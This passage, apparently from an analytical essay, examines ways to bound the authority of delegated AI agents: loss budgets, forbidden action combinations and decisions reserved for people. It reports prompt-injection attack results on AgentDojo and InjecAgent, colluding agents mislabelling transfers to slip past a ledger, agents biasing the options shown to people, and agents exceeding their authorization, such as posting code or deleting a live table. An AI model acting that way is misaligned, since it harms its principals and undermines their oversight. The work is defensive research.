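3. Otherwise it adds c to the reserved amount in all three. The check and the additions happen as one indivisible step.
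4. When the order goes through, the system marks c as committed. If someone cancels the order or the company recovers its money, the system refunds the charge.

Suppose an agent has used $5,000 of its $30,000 limit and proposes a $20,000 order, for which the charge is $10,400. The charge fits within the agent's own limit, but if the other agents have brought the company's ledger to $245,000 out of $250,000, the system refuses the order.

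Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose delegating authority through tokens measured in units of risk, which an agent spends rather than just presents. This would combine attenuation with conservation, but they do not test the tokens.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the budget in a simulation of the fifty purchasing agents introduced earlier, whose company tolerates a loss of $250,000. Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In an ordinary step, each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing an order, typically for about $15,000. A price alert raises that chance to 5 per cent for 50 steps, which produces about 125 proposals, compared with about 24 in the rest of the run.

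In the comparison system, each agent had limits on the size of an order ($50,000) and on how often it could buy. These checks approved every order, and losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With the budget, no run exceeded the tolerance. Losses averaged 0.48 times the tolerance because a full ledger charges 52 cents per dollar of orders, while the average loss is 25 cents per dollar.

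With local checks only, losses stayed within the $250,000 tolerance for ten agents, but reached 2.4 times the tolerance for fifty, 9.7 times for two hundred and 48 times for a thousand. This increase follows from the set-up, because losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents while the tolerance stays fixed. It does show that limits on individual agents stop protecting a company that keeps adding agents. With the budget, losses stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size.

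A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, did worse than the budget. It let losses reach 1.03 times the tolerance even when it detected them instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 steps late. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments got all of it past the local checks but only $459,000 past the budget.

The budget also blocked a lot of legitimate buying. Routine orders typically used about 85 per cent of it, so only 14 per cent of the orders prompted by the alert went through, and later routine orders had to wait for the budget to refill. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Letting people approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93 per cent of the routine buying after the burst and added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

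In a mix of refundable and final purchases, a budget charged by residual loss allowed 1.8 times as much buying as a cap on total price. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the purchases became more alike.

### What happens when the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget, but actual losses can exceed it if the charges are too low. When colluding agents registered final transfers as refundable, about $1 million got through and 77 per cent of runs exceeded the tolerance. The registry exists to prevent this, so the company has to protect the registry and the people who maintain it as carefully as it protects the ledger.

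The other failure can occur without an attacker. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler had the event that triggered the buying also cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, as might happen if everyone tried to return the same goods at once. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, although the ledger showed nothing wrong. A full ledger covers about $480,000 of orders, so the company loses about $360,000 if it recovers only a quarter of that.

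Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five steps, 39 per cent of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was as bad as never detecting the change.

To test whether agents act together, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they compared repeated attempts at 165 tasks. The choice of outside action, such as a refund or a cancellation, depended on the task far more than chance would explain. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark task usually has a right answer that competent agents should agree on.

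The results from AgentDojo are more informative, because agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent took the same type of outside action, and the lowest figure for any of the 35 instructions was 48 per cent. This is good evidence that a shared trigger can make many agents act alike. It doesn't show that recovery gets worse when they do, and worse recovery caused the 59 per cent failure rate.

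Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that agents built on the same model share a risk that doesn't shrink as a company adds agents. If a fault in the model has a 1 per cent chance of making every agent fail, a thousand agents still have at least a 1 per cent chance of all failing together. The numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to any component the agents share.

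### Which measures of loss can be added

A ledger adds charges, so its total is meaningful only if the quantities being charged can be added. For example, two actions might each have a 4 per cent chance of losing $100.

The expected loss is $4 each and $8 together, because averages always add:

E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]

This holds whether the losses are independent or always happen together. The total is $8 in both cases, but the chance of losing $200 is 0.16 per cent if the losses are independent and 4 per cent if they always happen together.

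Chances of failure don't add exactly, but their sum is an upper limit:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Here the limit is 8 per cent, and the chance that at least one action fails cannot exceed it, however the failures are related. That chance is 7.84 per cent if the failures are independent, 4 per cent if the actions always fail together, and 8 per cent if they never fail together.

Quantiles have no such limit. Each action has a 96 per cent chance of losing nothing, so its 95 per cent quantile is zero. If the two are independent, the chance that neither loses anything is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent. That is less than 95 per cent, so the quantile for the pair is $100. *Risk measures and Margining control* (2016) uses two bonds with the same numbers to make this point. In an agent's ledger, a hundred independent actions like these would have a total charge of zero, despite an expected loss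 of $400 and a 98 per cent chance of losing something.

Adding quantiles can also overstate the risk. In an example from the FAIR Institute's *How to Delegate Risk*, two data centres have a 90 per cent chance of losing no more than $2 million and $1 million a year respectively. The 90 per cent figure for both together is $2.5 million, less than the $3 million sum, because they rarely have a bad year at the same time. The total loss from the simulated purchases likewise stayed well below the sum of the charges, because the losses were moderate, frequent and independent.

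Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the problem and mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. For each $100 action it is $80, since four of the worst five cases in every hundred lose $100 and the fifth loses nothing. The two charges add up to $160. The pair's actual expected shortfall is about $103 if the losses are independent and $160 if they always coincide, so the sum is a safe limit. *Expected Shortfall* argues that every sensible measure of risk should have this property, and *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* points out that a measure without it can reward a firm for splitting itself in two.

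Expected shortfall is less reliable when an agent chooses its actions along the way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent accepts a certain loss of $80 or a 4 per cent chance of losing $100. Either choice has an expected shortfall of $80, measured as the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Before the toss, there is a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $80, so the expected shortfall is $88. A ledger that charged $80 after the toss would have charged $8 too little.

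Expected losses and failure chances avoid this problem if each charge is correct given everything that has already happened, but that condition is hard to meet. In the simulated burst, a charge based on average losses in normal times would have been 25 cents per dollar when it should have been 75, so changing the measure would not have fixed the stale prices.

### A budget for the chance of disaster

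Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, builds a budget from the rule for failure chances. A principal first defines what counts as a catastrophe, such as leaking customer data, and sets the largest acceptable chance δ that a run causes one. Before a sub-agent takes an action that could cause the catastrophe, a gatekeeper outside the agents deducts an upper limit on the chance that it will. If aᵢ is the amount deducted for action i, Wang requires

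P(action i causes a catastrophe, given everything known so far) ≤ aᵢ

and a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ. The chance of any catastrophe is at most the sum of the separate chances, and that sum is at most δ. The proof works for any number of sub-agents, however their failures are related. An orchestrator can also divide its balance among sub-agents under the conservation rule.

The words "everything known so far" matter because orchestrators are selective. Suppose half of all proposed actions are harmless and half have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A monitor that rates every proposal at 1 per cent is right on average. If the orchestrator mostly picks the riskier half, perhaps because hard problems need powerful tools, the real figure is close to 2 per cent. A 5 per cent budget would then allow five actions with a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent.

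Wang charges nothing for creating a sub-agent that works in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't cause the catastrophe. If ten sub-agents each write a software fix in a private copy of the code, only the one whose fix the orchestrator installs uses any of the budget. In a simulation with a budget of 5 per cent and a charge of 1 per cent, charging for each sub-agent at creation limited the orchestrator to five candidates. Charging only for the chosen one let it consider fourteen, and the result was 5.75 per cent better. The simulation assumes that more candidates help, so it illustrates the advantage but doesn't show how large it would be in practice.

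The charge stays on the ledger once a sub-agent has been able to act, and another attempt needs a new charge. Human approval doesn't waive the charge, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would record an approved excess in a separate allowance.

Wang also calculates the risk of catastrophe when authority spreads from agent to agent without a fixed budget. If each agent with authority creates m candidates and gives a fraction s of them authority, it adds m × s new agents with authority on average. Wang assumes that each agent with authority has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that the whole tree of agents causes one is then 1.2 per cent when m × s is 0.6, 9.7 per cent when it is 1, and 52 per cent when it is 1.4.

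In the last case, making each agent five hundred times safer reduces the total only to 51 per cent, because the tree has about a 51 per cent chance of growing forever. Real chains eventually end, so this floor doesn't apply to them directly, but the calculation shows why an orchestrator that creates three candidates per agent should give authority to fewer than one in three.

Wang's theorem doesn't give a way to find valid charges, and Wang says a score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself. The method also treats every catastrophe as equally bad, so the principal would need a separate budget for smaller losses.

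### Setting aside reserves like an insurer

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance. Each action has a safe default. The agent's default for a large refund is to draft it for a person to approve, and for a deletion it is to record the proposal without deleting anything. The system estimates how much more the action could lose than its default, adds a safety margin, and sets that sum aside as a reserve. If the remaining budget can't cover the reserve, the agent has to take the default.

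Chen makes quantile reserves additive by also budgeting the chance that each is exceeded. If the loss from action i exceeds its reserve with probability at most αᵢ, and the αᵢ sum to at most α, then the probability that any loss exceeds its reserve is at most α. If a total error of 5 per cent is split equally between the two $100 actions, each gets 2.5 per cent. Each reserve is then the 97.5 per cent quantile, which is $100 instead of zero, so the absurd result no longer arises.

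The charge per action rises with the number of actions. Splitting a 5 per cent error over 50 of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchases would leave 0.1 per cent for each and raise the charge from 52 to about 76 cents per dollar. A $250,000 budget would then cover about $330,000 of orders instead of $480,000. That reduction seems reasonable in exchange for a guarantee that holds even if the losses aren't independent, although the loss estimates still have to be right.

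Chen applied the method to four settings and measured the budget needed to release half the authority agents requested. A database needed 22 times the budget of a simulated refund desk, so a company can't sensibly copy a budget from one kind of work to another.

In a live test, three models, all now dated, had to remove a database table that looked unused but wasn't. Deleting it required a reserve of about 6,360 units, so no model could delete it with a budget of 500. With a budget of 6,500, both OpenAI models deleted it in all five attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. A loss budget limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that fit within the budget.

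Chen also found a gap in an early version. A budget of 500 blocked a $500 refund, which needed a reserve of 675, but allowed ten $50 coupons for the same customer because they needed no reserve. Chen closed the gap by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and calculating the reserve for the whole bundle before releasing any part of it.

### Simpler scores and expected costs

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an earlier irreversibility budget that avoids estimating losses. Military agents would score each tool call from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and an agent whose total reaches its limit would have to pause until a person authorises it to continue. In an example with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a limit of 5 and the group has a limit of 25, so they can't all use their full allowances.

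Additive irreversibility scores are easy to apply, but an action can score no more than 1, however serious its consequences. In Sahoo's example, authorising the release of a weapon scores 1, so it uses as much of the budget as ten minor actions scored at 0.1 each. A limit of 5 would by itself let a drone take five fully irreversible actions before pausing. Sahoo lists calibration of the framework's measures as a limitation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider additive scores suitable for a few closely supervised agents but not for large groups.

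The Delegation Risk Framework, a website that adapts methods from finance and nuclear safety, uses expected loss instead. It multiplies the probability of each possible harm by the damage and adds the results. In its example, a research assistant consists of three agents with a monthly budget of $2,000:

| Agent | Possible harm | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misreports a paper | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
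| Summariser | Leaks private data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Installs faulty code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Installs malicious code | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong agent | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The total is $1,770, which is within the budget and is correct whether or not the failures are related. But a small chance of losing $1 million can use as much of the budget as a 2 per cent chance of losing $5,000. A company that could survive losing $5,000 but not $1 million would also need a limit on large losses.

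The Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* shows how to divide a total when the parts don't simply add. Each part receives a share based on how much the total would change if that part grew slightly. Suppose two sub-agents have independent losses with standard deviations of $3,000 and $4,000. Their combined loss has a standard deviation of $5,000, which the method divides into shares of $1,800 and $3,200. But if the second sub-agent stops working, the first one's share rises to $3,000 even though it has changed nothing. That makes the method awkward for delegation, where a sub-agent needs an allowance that doesn't depend on what the others are doing.

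### Can anyone set the prices?

The main objection to loss budgets is that the charges are guesses. In the research assistant example, the 5 per cent chance of faulty code accounts for more than half of the total. If the real figure is 6.2 per cent, the total is over the budget, and few companies could tell those two probabilities apart. The probabilities of rare disasters are even harder to estimate. To be 95 per cent confident that an action goes wrong no more than once in 10,000 times, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

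Mohammadi and Bindschaedler reply that charges should err on the high side. When they halved the correct charges in their simulation, 32 per cent of runs exceeded the tolerance without any warning. When they made the charges four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5 per cent of the buying they proposed, but the company would notice that and could correct it.

This is a good reason to prefer high charges, and it means that a budget can be useful without exact charges. The drawback is that high charges will block some useful orders. Managers will see every order that is blocked, but they may not see that a charge is too low until there is a serious loss. There will therefore usually be pressure to cut charges, so the people who set them should not be the ones whose work they hold up.

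Better evidence about recovery would also help. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the specific steps for undoing an action before anyone approves it. A company could then base the charge on the loss those steps would not recover, and charge the full loss if the system found no way to undo the action.

Some losses are hard to price. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets where money, data exposure and interrupted service can't be measured on one scale. The company can estimate the possible loss on an order of desks from prices, cancellation terms and past returns, but it may have no such information for a leaked contract.

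## The case that authority is not a quantity

It is hard to put a number on the harm from a leaked contract, partly because the damage an email can do depends on what its sender has already read. According to the last of the four views, better numbers would not solve this problem, because a running total leaves out much of what authority consists of: how actions combine, which options an agent shows to people, how it interprets its instructions, and which decisions no agent should make.

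### Why fixed charges cannot forbid a pair

Suppose a company is happy for an agent to read two confidential files or to send two outside emails, but not to do one of each. Let each file use r units of a budget B, and each email s units. The agent can read two files only if 2r ≤ B, and it can send two emails only if 2s ≤ B. Adding the two conditions and dividing by two gives

r + s ≤ B

so the budget also covers one file and one email. Any fixed charges high enough to block the pair would also block either two files or two emails. Separate budgets for files and emails don't help, because an agent with enough for two of each can do one of each.

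Muruaga designed the Agentic Principal Chain to deal with such combinations. It is a record of what the agents in a delegation chain may do and what they have done so far. A gateway outside the models consults the record before every tool call. The record describes each agent's permissions as a scope

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it must not complete. Delegation narrows R, A and D by ordinary attenuation. The forbidden combinations accumulate instead, so the sub-agent must obey the orchestrator's list as well as its own. Every sub-agent inherits the whole of a ban, whereas a budget has to be divided.

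The record also sets six ceilings, none of which can rise along the chain. They cover the depth of delegation, the cumulative "blast radius", the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of actions from different domains, and the cost of computing. The blast radius is calculated from a score between 0 and 1 for each resource. The score depends on how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. In Muruaga's illustration, sending an outside email scores 0.78. The score is the same whether or not the agent has read anything confidential, so an email that leaks data adds as much to the total as a routine message.

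### Composition closure

Composition closure catches the leak by applying the list X to the whole history of a session. If the list forbids reading confidential files together with sending outside email, an agent that has done one can't do the other. The order doesn't matter for pairs, so an agent that has emailed a supplier can't open a confidential file, even though the email can't have leaked it. For attacks in stages, such as reading a document, copying it elsewhere and then sending the copy to a colleague, Muruaga adds forbidden sequences of three or more actions.

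Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if three conditions hold: every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions, the list doesn't change during the session, and the gateway decides requests one at a time. The proof is that when an agent requests the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses.

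The list is difficult to write. Muruaga needed a manageable three to nine pairs for each area of work, but omitting even one can let attacks through. With the complete list, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, a public benchmark, but it let 39.9 per cent through after Muruaga removed one pair. A company can lift a ban when the declared task needs both actions, such as reading a contract and emailing it to outside lawyers, but the rule then gives no protection against misuse of that pair. An attacker who reads in one session and sends in another also gets through, because each session starts with a new history.

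Muruaga also ran tests on AgentDojo that assumed an attacker fully controlled the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Benchmark | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data | InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm | InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
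| Sending data out | AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The results match the argument well. The gateway stopped attacks that needed a combination of actions, but it often missed single harmful actions of a type the agent was allowed to take. Most of the surviving AgentDojo attacks created calendar events when the user's own task also involved writing to the system, so the gateway couldn't distinguish the malicious writes from the legitimate ones by type.

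These results don't show that a company needs rules about combinations to block such attacks. In Muruaga's comparison, Progent, which checks tool calls against handwritten policies, also reduced successful attacks to zero, with similar rates of task completion. Narrow permissions may therefore be enough to block many of the attacks in these benchmarks.

The protection also prevented legitimate work. On 949 attacked tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every request that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those requests. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most in banking, from 69 to 50 per cent.

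### A theorem about one chain

Muruaga's other theorem concerns how much an attacker could reach by taking over an agent somewhere along the chain. For the agent at position i, it defines

BR(i) = the resources in the agent's scope with a score no higher than the blast radius it has left

and proves that BR(i) is always a subset of BR(i − 1). A sub-agent can therefore never reach a resource that its parent could not. The proof relies on two facts about each delegation: the scope and ceilings can't grow, and the sub-agent starts with everything its parent has already used counted against it.

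Like attenuation, this doesn't limit the combined effect of several sub-agents. Suppose an orchestrator has a blast-radius ceiling of 1.0 and has used none of it. Under Muruaga's default setting, each sub-agent's ceiling is 70 per cent of its parent's, or 0.7. Three sub-agents could each alter a shared team document, which scores 0.40, and use 1.2 in total, although each one satisfies the theorem. A single running total for the session would stop the third alteration, but the theorem doesn't require one. Muruaga's 99 tests of delegation used chains of two to eight steps, so they don't show whether several sub-agents of one orchestrator can together exceed its ceiling.

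Composition closure does apply to siblings, because all agents in a session share one history. If one sub-agent reads a confidential file and another tries to email an outsider, the gateway checks the email request against a history that includes the read. But the gateway must process requests one at a time, or each sub-agent could pass the check before the other's action appeared in the history.

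### Steering a choice without making it

An agent can also decide an outcome without taking the final action. Suppose the purchasing orchestrator has used its three orders, and a manager now places every order by hand. The orchestrator still searches for suppliers, and it shows the manager three but leaves out the cheapest. When the manager picks one, the ledger deducts nothing from the orchestrator's budget, although the orchestrator did most of the choosing.

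In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the bank Santander, argue that an agent's autonomy needs separate values for thinking, selecting and acting, instead of a single value. Selection power, as they call it, includes generating the options, choosing which ones people see, and deciding how to describe them. A bank might let an agent reason freely but restrict its power to select. If the bank restricts only the agent's actions, every option that reaches a manager may comply with the rules while the ones the bank would have preferred never appear.

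Their design takes most of the selecting away from the agent. A fixed program generates the options, and the agent may only score them and give reasons. Another program removes options that break the rules or score too low, keeps a mix of types, and makes the final selection by weighted lottery. The system commits to the random numbers before the agent scores anything and reveals them afterwards, so the agent can't tailor its scores to the draw. A last check requires arguments for and against each option and shuffles their order.

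De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 tasks from three financial settings, using five kinds of attack. Even with every safeguard on, 45 per cent of attacks biased the options presented without triggering a block. Across all versions of the design, exaggerating the scores worked 83 per cent of the time, while attempts to influence the order never worked. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz emphasise that the agent could not guarantee any option a place, but this is a modest achievement, since their figures imply that the most favoured option appeared in more than 80 per cent of runs on average. Some options may have deserved their place, but an agent that can raise an option's chances this easily still has a lot of power over the result.

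The Santander tests had no human participants. A randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gives some evidence of how people respond. Fifty analysts studied a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

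The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agents' randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

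This is good evidence that an expert can approve a decision without having made it. But it only covers persuasion, since the agents argued for one option without hiding the other. Leaving an option out could be harder to detect, since the manager has nothing to compare the list with.

### Authority that depends on interpretation

Budgets and permissions both assume that someone has already settled what the agent is authorised to do, whereas the law on people who act for others allows for incomplete instructions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law on the subject, an agent must interpret the principal's words and circumstances and reasonably infer what the principal wants. The agent's authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", and in some situations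 the agent must ask for clarification.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction sets an exact budget but doesn't specify which website the agent may use, what it may sell, which customers it may target or how it may advertise. Two agents could therefore spend the same amount even if one stayed within its authority and the other went well beyond it.

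A principal often leaves such gaps on purpose, because the agent will know more when it has to decide. More detailed instructions would take longer to write and still miss some situations, and constant questions from the agent would remove much of the benefit of delegating. The law therefore adds a duty of loyalty, which forbids an agent from exploiting a gap to benefit itself or a third party. Kolt considers a similar duty necessary for AI agents but says that building it into their design is far from straightforward.

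Each delegation adds another round of interpretation. If a company asks for "suitable desks", the orchestrator has to decide what counts as suitable before it writes the sub-agent's prompt, and the sub-agent then has to interpret that prompt. According to the *Restatement*, an agent that appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does, but this rule doesn't help the sub-agent recognise a mistake before making it.

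### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents stay within limits expressed in ordinary language. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in all.

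Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account without permission. By design, the test environment allows such actions, but the agent can complete every task without them. A simulated user answers questions and refuses improper proposals, but only if the agent asks.

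Zhang and colleagues ran every task once in each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one of GLM 5.3. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

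The rate of unauthorised actions was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 per cent) as at high effort (19.1 per cent). Success was also a poor guide to whether an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1 per cent of completed tasks involved an unauthorised action. In matched pairs of tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Whether the action caused direct harm made no significant difference overall. A loss budget would deduct little or nothing for many of these actions, even though the user hadn't authorised them.

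The 19.2 per cent figure probably overstates how often agents do this in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures. It also comes from tests of agents without access controls. A company could have prevented the forum reply by withholding permission to post, if it had foreseen the risk, but a budget of one post would have allowed the reply.

The researchers fixed the boundary of the agent's authority in advance for every task, so the study doesn't directly show that the boundary is vague. The results on asking questions are more relevant. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work, but it doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The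 simulated user also had a fixed intention and always knew where the boundary was. A real manager who is asked the same question may not have decided yet, and would then set the boundary by answering.

### Decisions that no balance can buy

Some differences in authority are differences of kind. Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is involved only when the agent needs consent, and an observer can watch or stop the agent but doesn't otherwise take part.

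The levels of autonomy have an order but can't be added together. Two agents that consult their users don't amount to one agent that works unobserved, and an agent doesn't gain a level by saving budget. A purchasing agent with three orders might need its manager's consent for each one or for none. The ledger would look the same either way, but the manager's part in the decisions would be very different.

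Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, apply a similar idea to companies that use AI agents to develop new models. They propose that these companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, and shutting down agents. An agent would have no right to make a reserved decision, however much of its budget remained.

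Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, leave the companies to list the decisions reserved for people. According to their report, people at these companies still make the most consequential decisions, but it is unclear which ones the companies would leave to them as agents improve. Anthropic, for example, is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

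A reserved decision can still become a formality if people approve whatever an agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial with 50 analysts as a reason for concern. They suggest planting flawed proposals among the real ones and measuring how many of the flawed ones the responsible people reject. They also want companies to report any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. A list of reserved decisions is easier to defend than a figure for how much authority each decision uses, but someone still has to check that the list works.

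### A budget inside the rules

Defenders of budgets can accept that a total doesn't define an agent's authority and still argue that a company needs one. Rules about scope, combinations and reserved decisions would control what an agent may do, and the budget would control how often, as with the tokens and purses described earlier. The Agentic Principal Chain already requires a request to satisfy the ceilings as well as the other rules. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent limited to two transfers tried to make three, and the gateway refused the third. Composition closure alone would allow fifty identical van orders, because none of them completes a forbidden pair.

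This reply works well for combinations that someone has identified. Budget holders could do without a separate list by letting charges depend on what has already happened. Once an agent had read a confidential file, the charge for sending an outside email could exceed the entire budget. The argument against fixed charges would then no longer apply, and Wang's rule that each charge must reflect everything known so far already suggests this approach. But whoever sets the charges would need to know which combinations are dangerous, so the charges would reflect the same knowledge as Muruaga's list and have the same omissions.

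The reply also answers the argument about kind. A company can bar agents from making certain decisions and meter the rest. Pistillo and colleagues themselves recommend both reserving some decisions and measuring how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without approval.

Selection is harder to fit into a budget. The ledger could charge each order to the agent that recommended it, even if a manager gave the final approval. Wang's budget already keeps the charge when a person approves an action. Charging orders this way would limit the total buying an agent could steer, but not which supplier it favoured. The charge would be no higher if the agent hid the cheapest supplier than if it showed it. To reduce the agent's power over which supplier is chosen, the company would have to let someone or something else assemble the list, as the Santander design does.

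The reply is weakest on interpretation, because a ledger records authorised and unauthorised orders in the same way. A budget does limit the damage without anyone having to settle what the instructions meant. An agent allowed three orders can place only three, however loosely it reads "office equipment". But the limit makes the agent stop and ask only when its orders run out, and by then it may have misread the instruction three times.

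## What could count as one decision

A budget of three orders works because everyone can recognise an order, but a decision is much harder to recognise. The four views first disagree about whether authority has a usable unit. Advocates of narrow permissions need no unit because they count nothing. Advocates of resource budgets choose a unit that a machine can count exactly, while advocates of loss budgets choose one that reflects what the principal fears. Sceptics reply that any unit leaves out too much of what authority is. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, write that autonomy "quantifies" an agent's decision-making authority, and they separate it from the agent's abilities and from ordinary limits on its resources, but they offer no unit.

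The most direct proposal is to count decisions. *Agent Autonomy Budgets* (2026), a post by ArkForge, a company that sells verification for agents, gives ten decisions per task as a sample limit. In its main example, a support agent reads 47 tickets, sorts them by priority, drafts 12 replies, sends 8 of them, passes 4 tickets to people and updates all 47 priority labels. ArkForge treats the 47 classifications, 12 drafts and 8 sent replies as independent decisions, which makes 67. Counting each kind of work as one decision would give six, so whether the run exceeds a budget of ten depends on the counting method.

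### Five tests for a unit

A unit has to pass five tests before a company can rely on it:

1. Trusted infrastructure can observe it, so the company doesn't depend on the agent's own count.
2. The company knows the maximum charge before the action, while it can still refuse.
3. An agent can't lower the total by splitting, merging or relabelling its actions.
4. The charges for the parts add up to at least the right charge for the whole.
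5. The unit tracks what the principal cares about.

Each of the last four tests rules out a failure from the earlier sections: the token overrun, the final transfers registered as refundable, the gambles charged at zero, and the customer database deletion that used little of the budget.

The table applies the tests to seven candidates. It assumes that every tool call passes through a gateway that the agents can't avoid.

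| Unit | Observable | Known beforehand | Resists regrouping | Adds up | Tracks what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or computing time | Yes | Yes, with a cap on each call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steps and tool calls | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Money | Yes | If the price is fixed or capped | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Number of irreversible effects | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Estimated loss | Only the estimate | Yes | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure | Yes, if the estimates are good |
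| Commitments without a signature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Bits of discretion | Only with a fixed list of options | Only with a fixed list of options | Splitting, but not relabelling | Yes | No |

### Tokens, calls, money and losses

As units for counting decisions, tokens and computing time fail only on relevance. An agent that merges two prompts lowers its total, but it also uses fewer tokens, so the total still includes everything it used.

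Tool calls are easier to game. An agent can send 500 emails with 500 calls, or with one call that runs a script. Counting each call as one decision therefore rewards the agent for working in bulk, which makes any mistake bigger and gives a monitor fewer chances to catch it. The company could limit each call to one recipient, but a general tool such as a command line has no obvious limit of this kind.

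Counting irreversible effects has the same weakness, since an agent allowed three orders can put 500 desks in one of them. The gateway also can't determine from a request alone whether the action can be undone. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, so somebody has to classify the actions first.

Money is a better unit because splitting a purchase doesn't change its total. A $40,000 van uses $40,000 of the budget whether the agent pays at once or in ten instalments. The ledger has to charge the whole commitment, since a three-year contract at $1,000 a month would count as a $1,000 purchase if the ledger charged only the first payment. A contract billed by usage therefore needs a cap, so that there is a maximum to charge. But a money budget doesn't account for whether an action can be undone or for harm that involves no spending, so a refundable order uses as much of the budget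 as a final one, and deleting the customer database uses none.

Estimated loss comes closest to what the principal cares about, but it is only as good as the estimate. The ledger can record an estimate immediately, while the actual loss may take months to appear. Expected losses and probabilities of failure can pass the tests on regrouping and adding up, but quantiles fail both.

### Decisions that nobody signed

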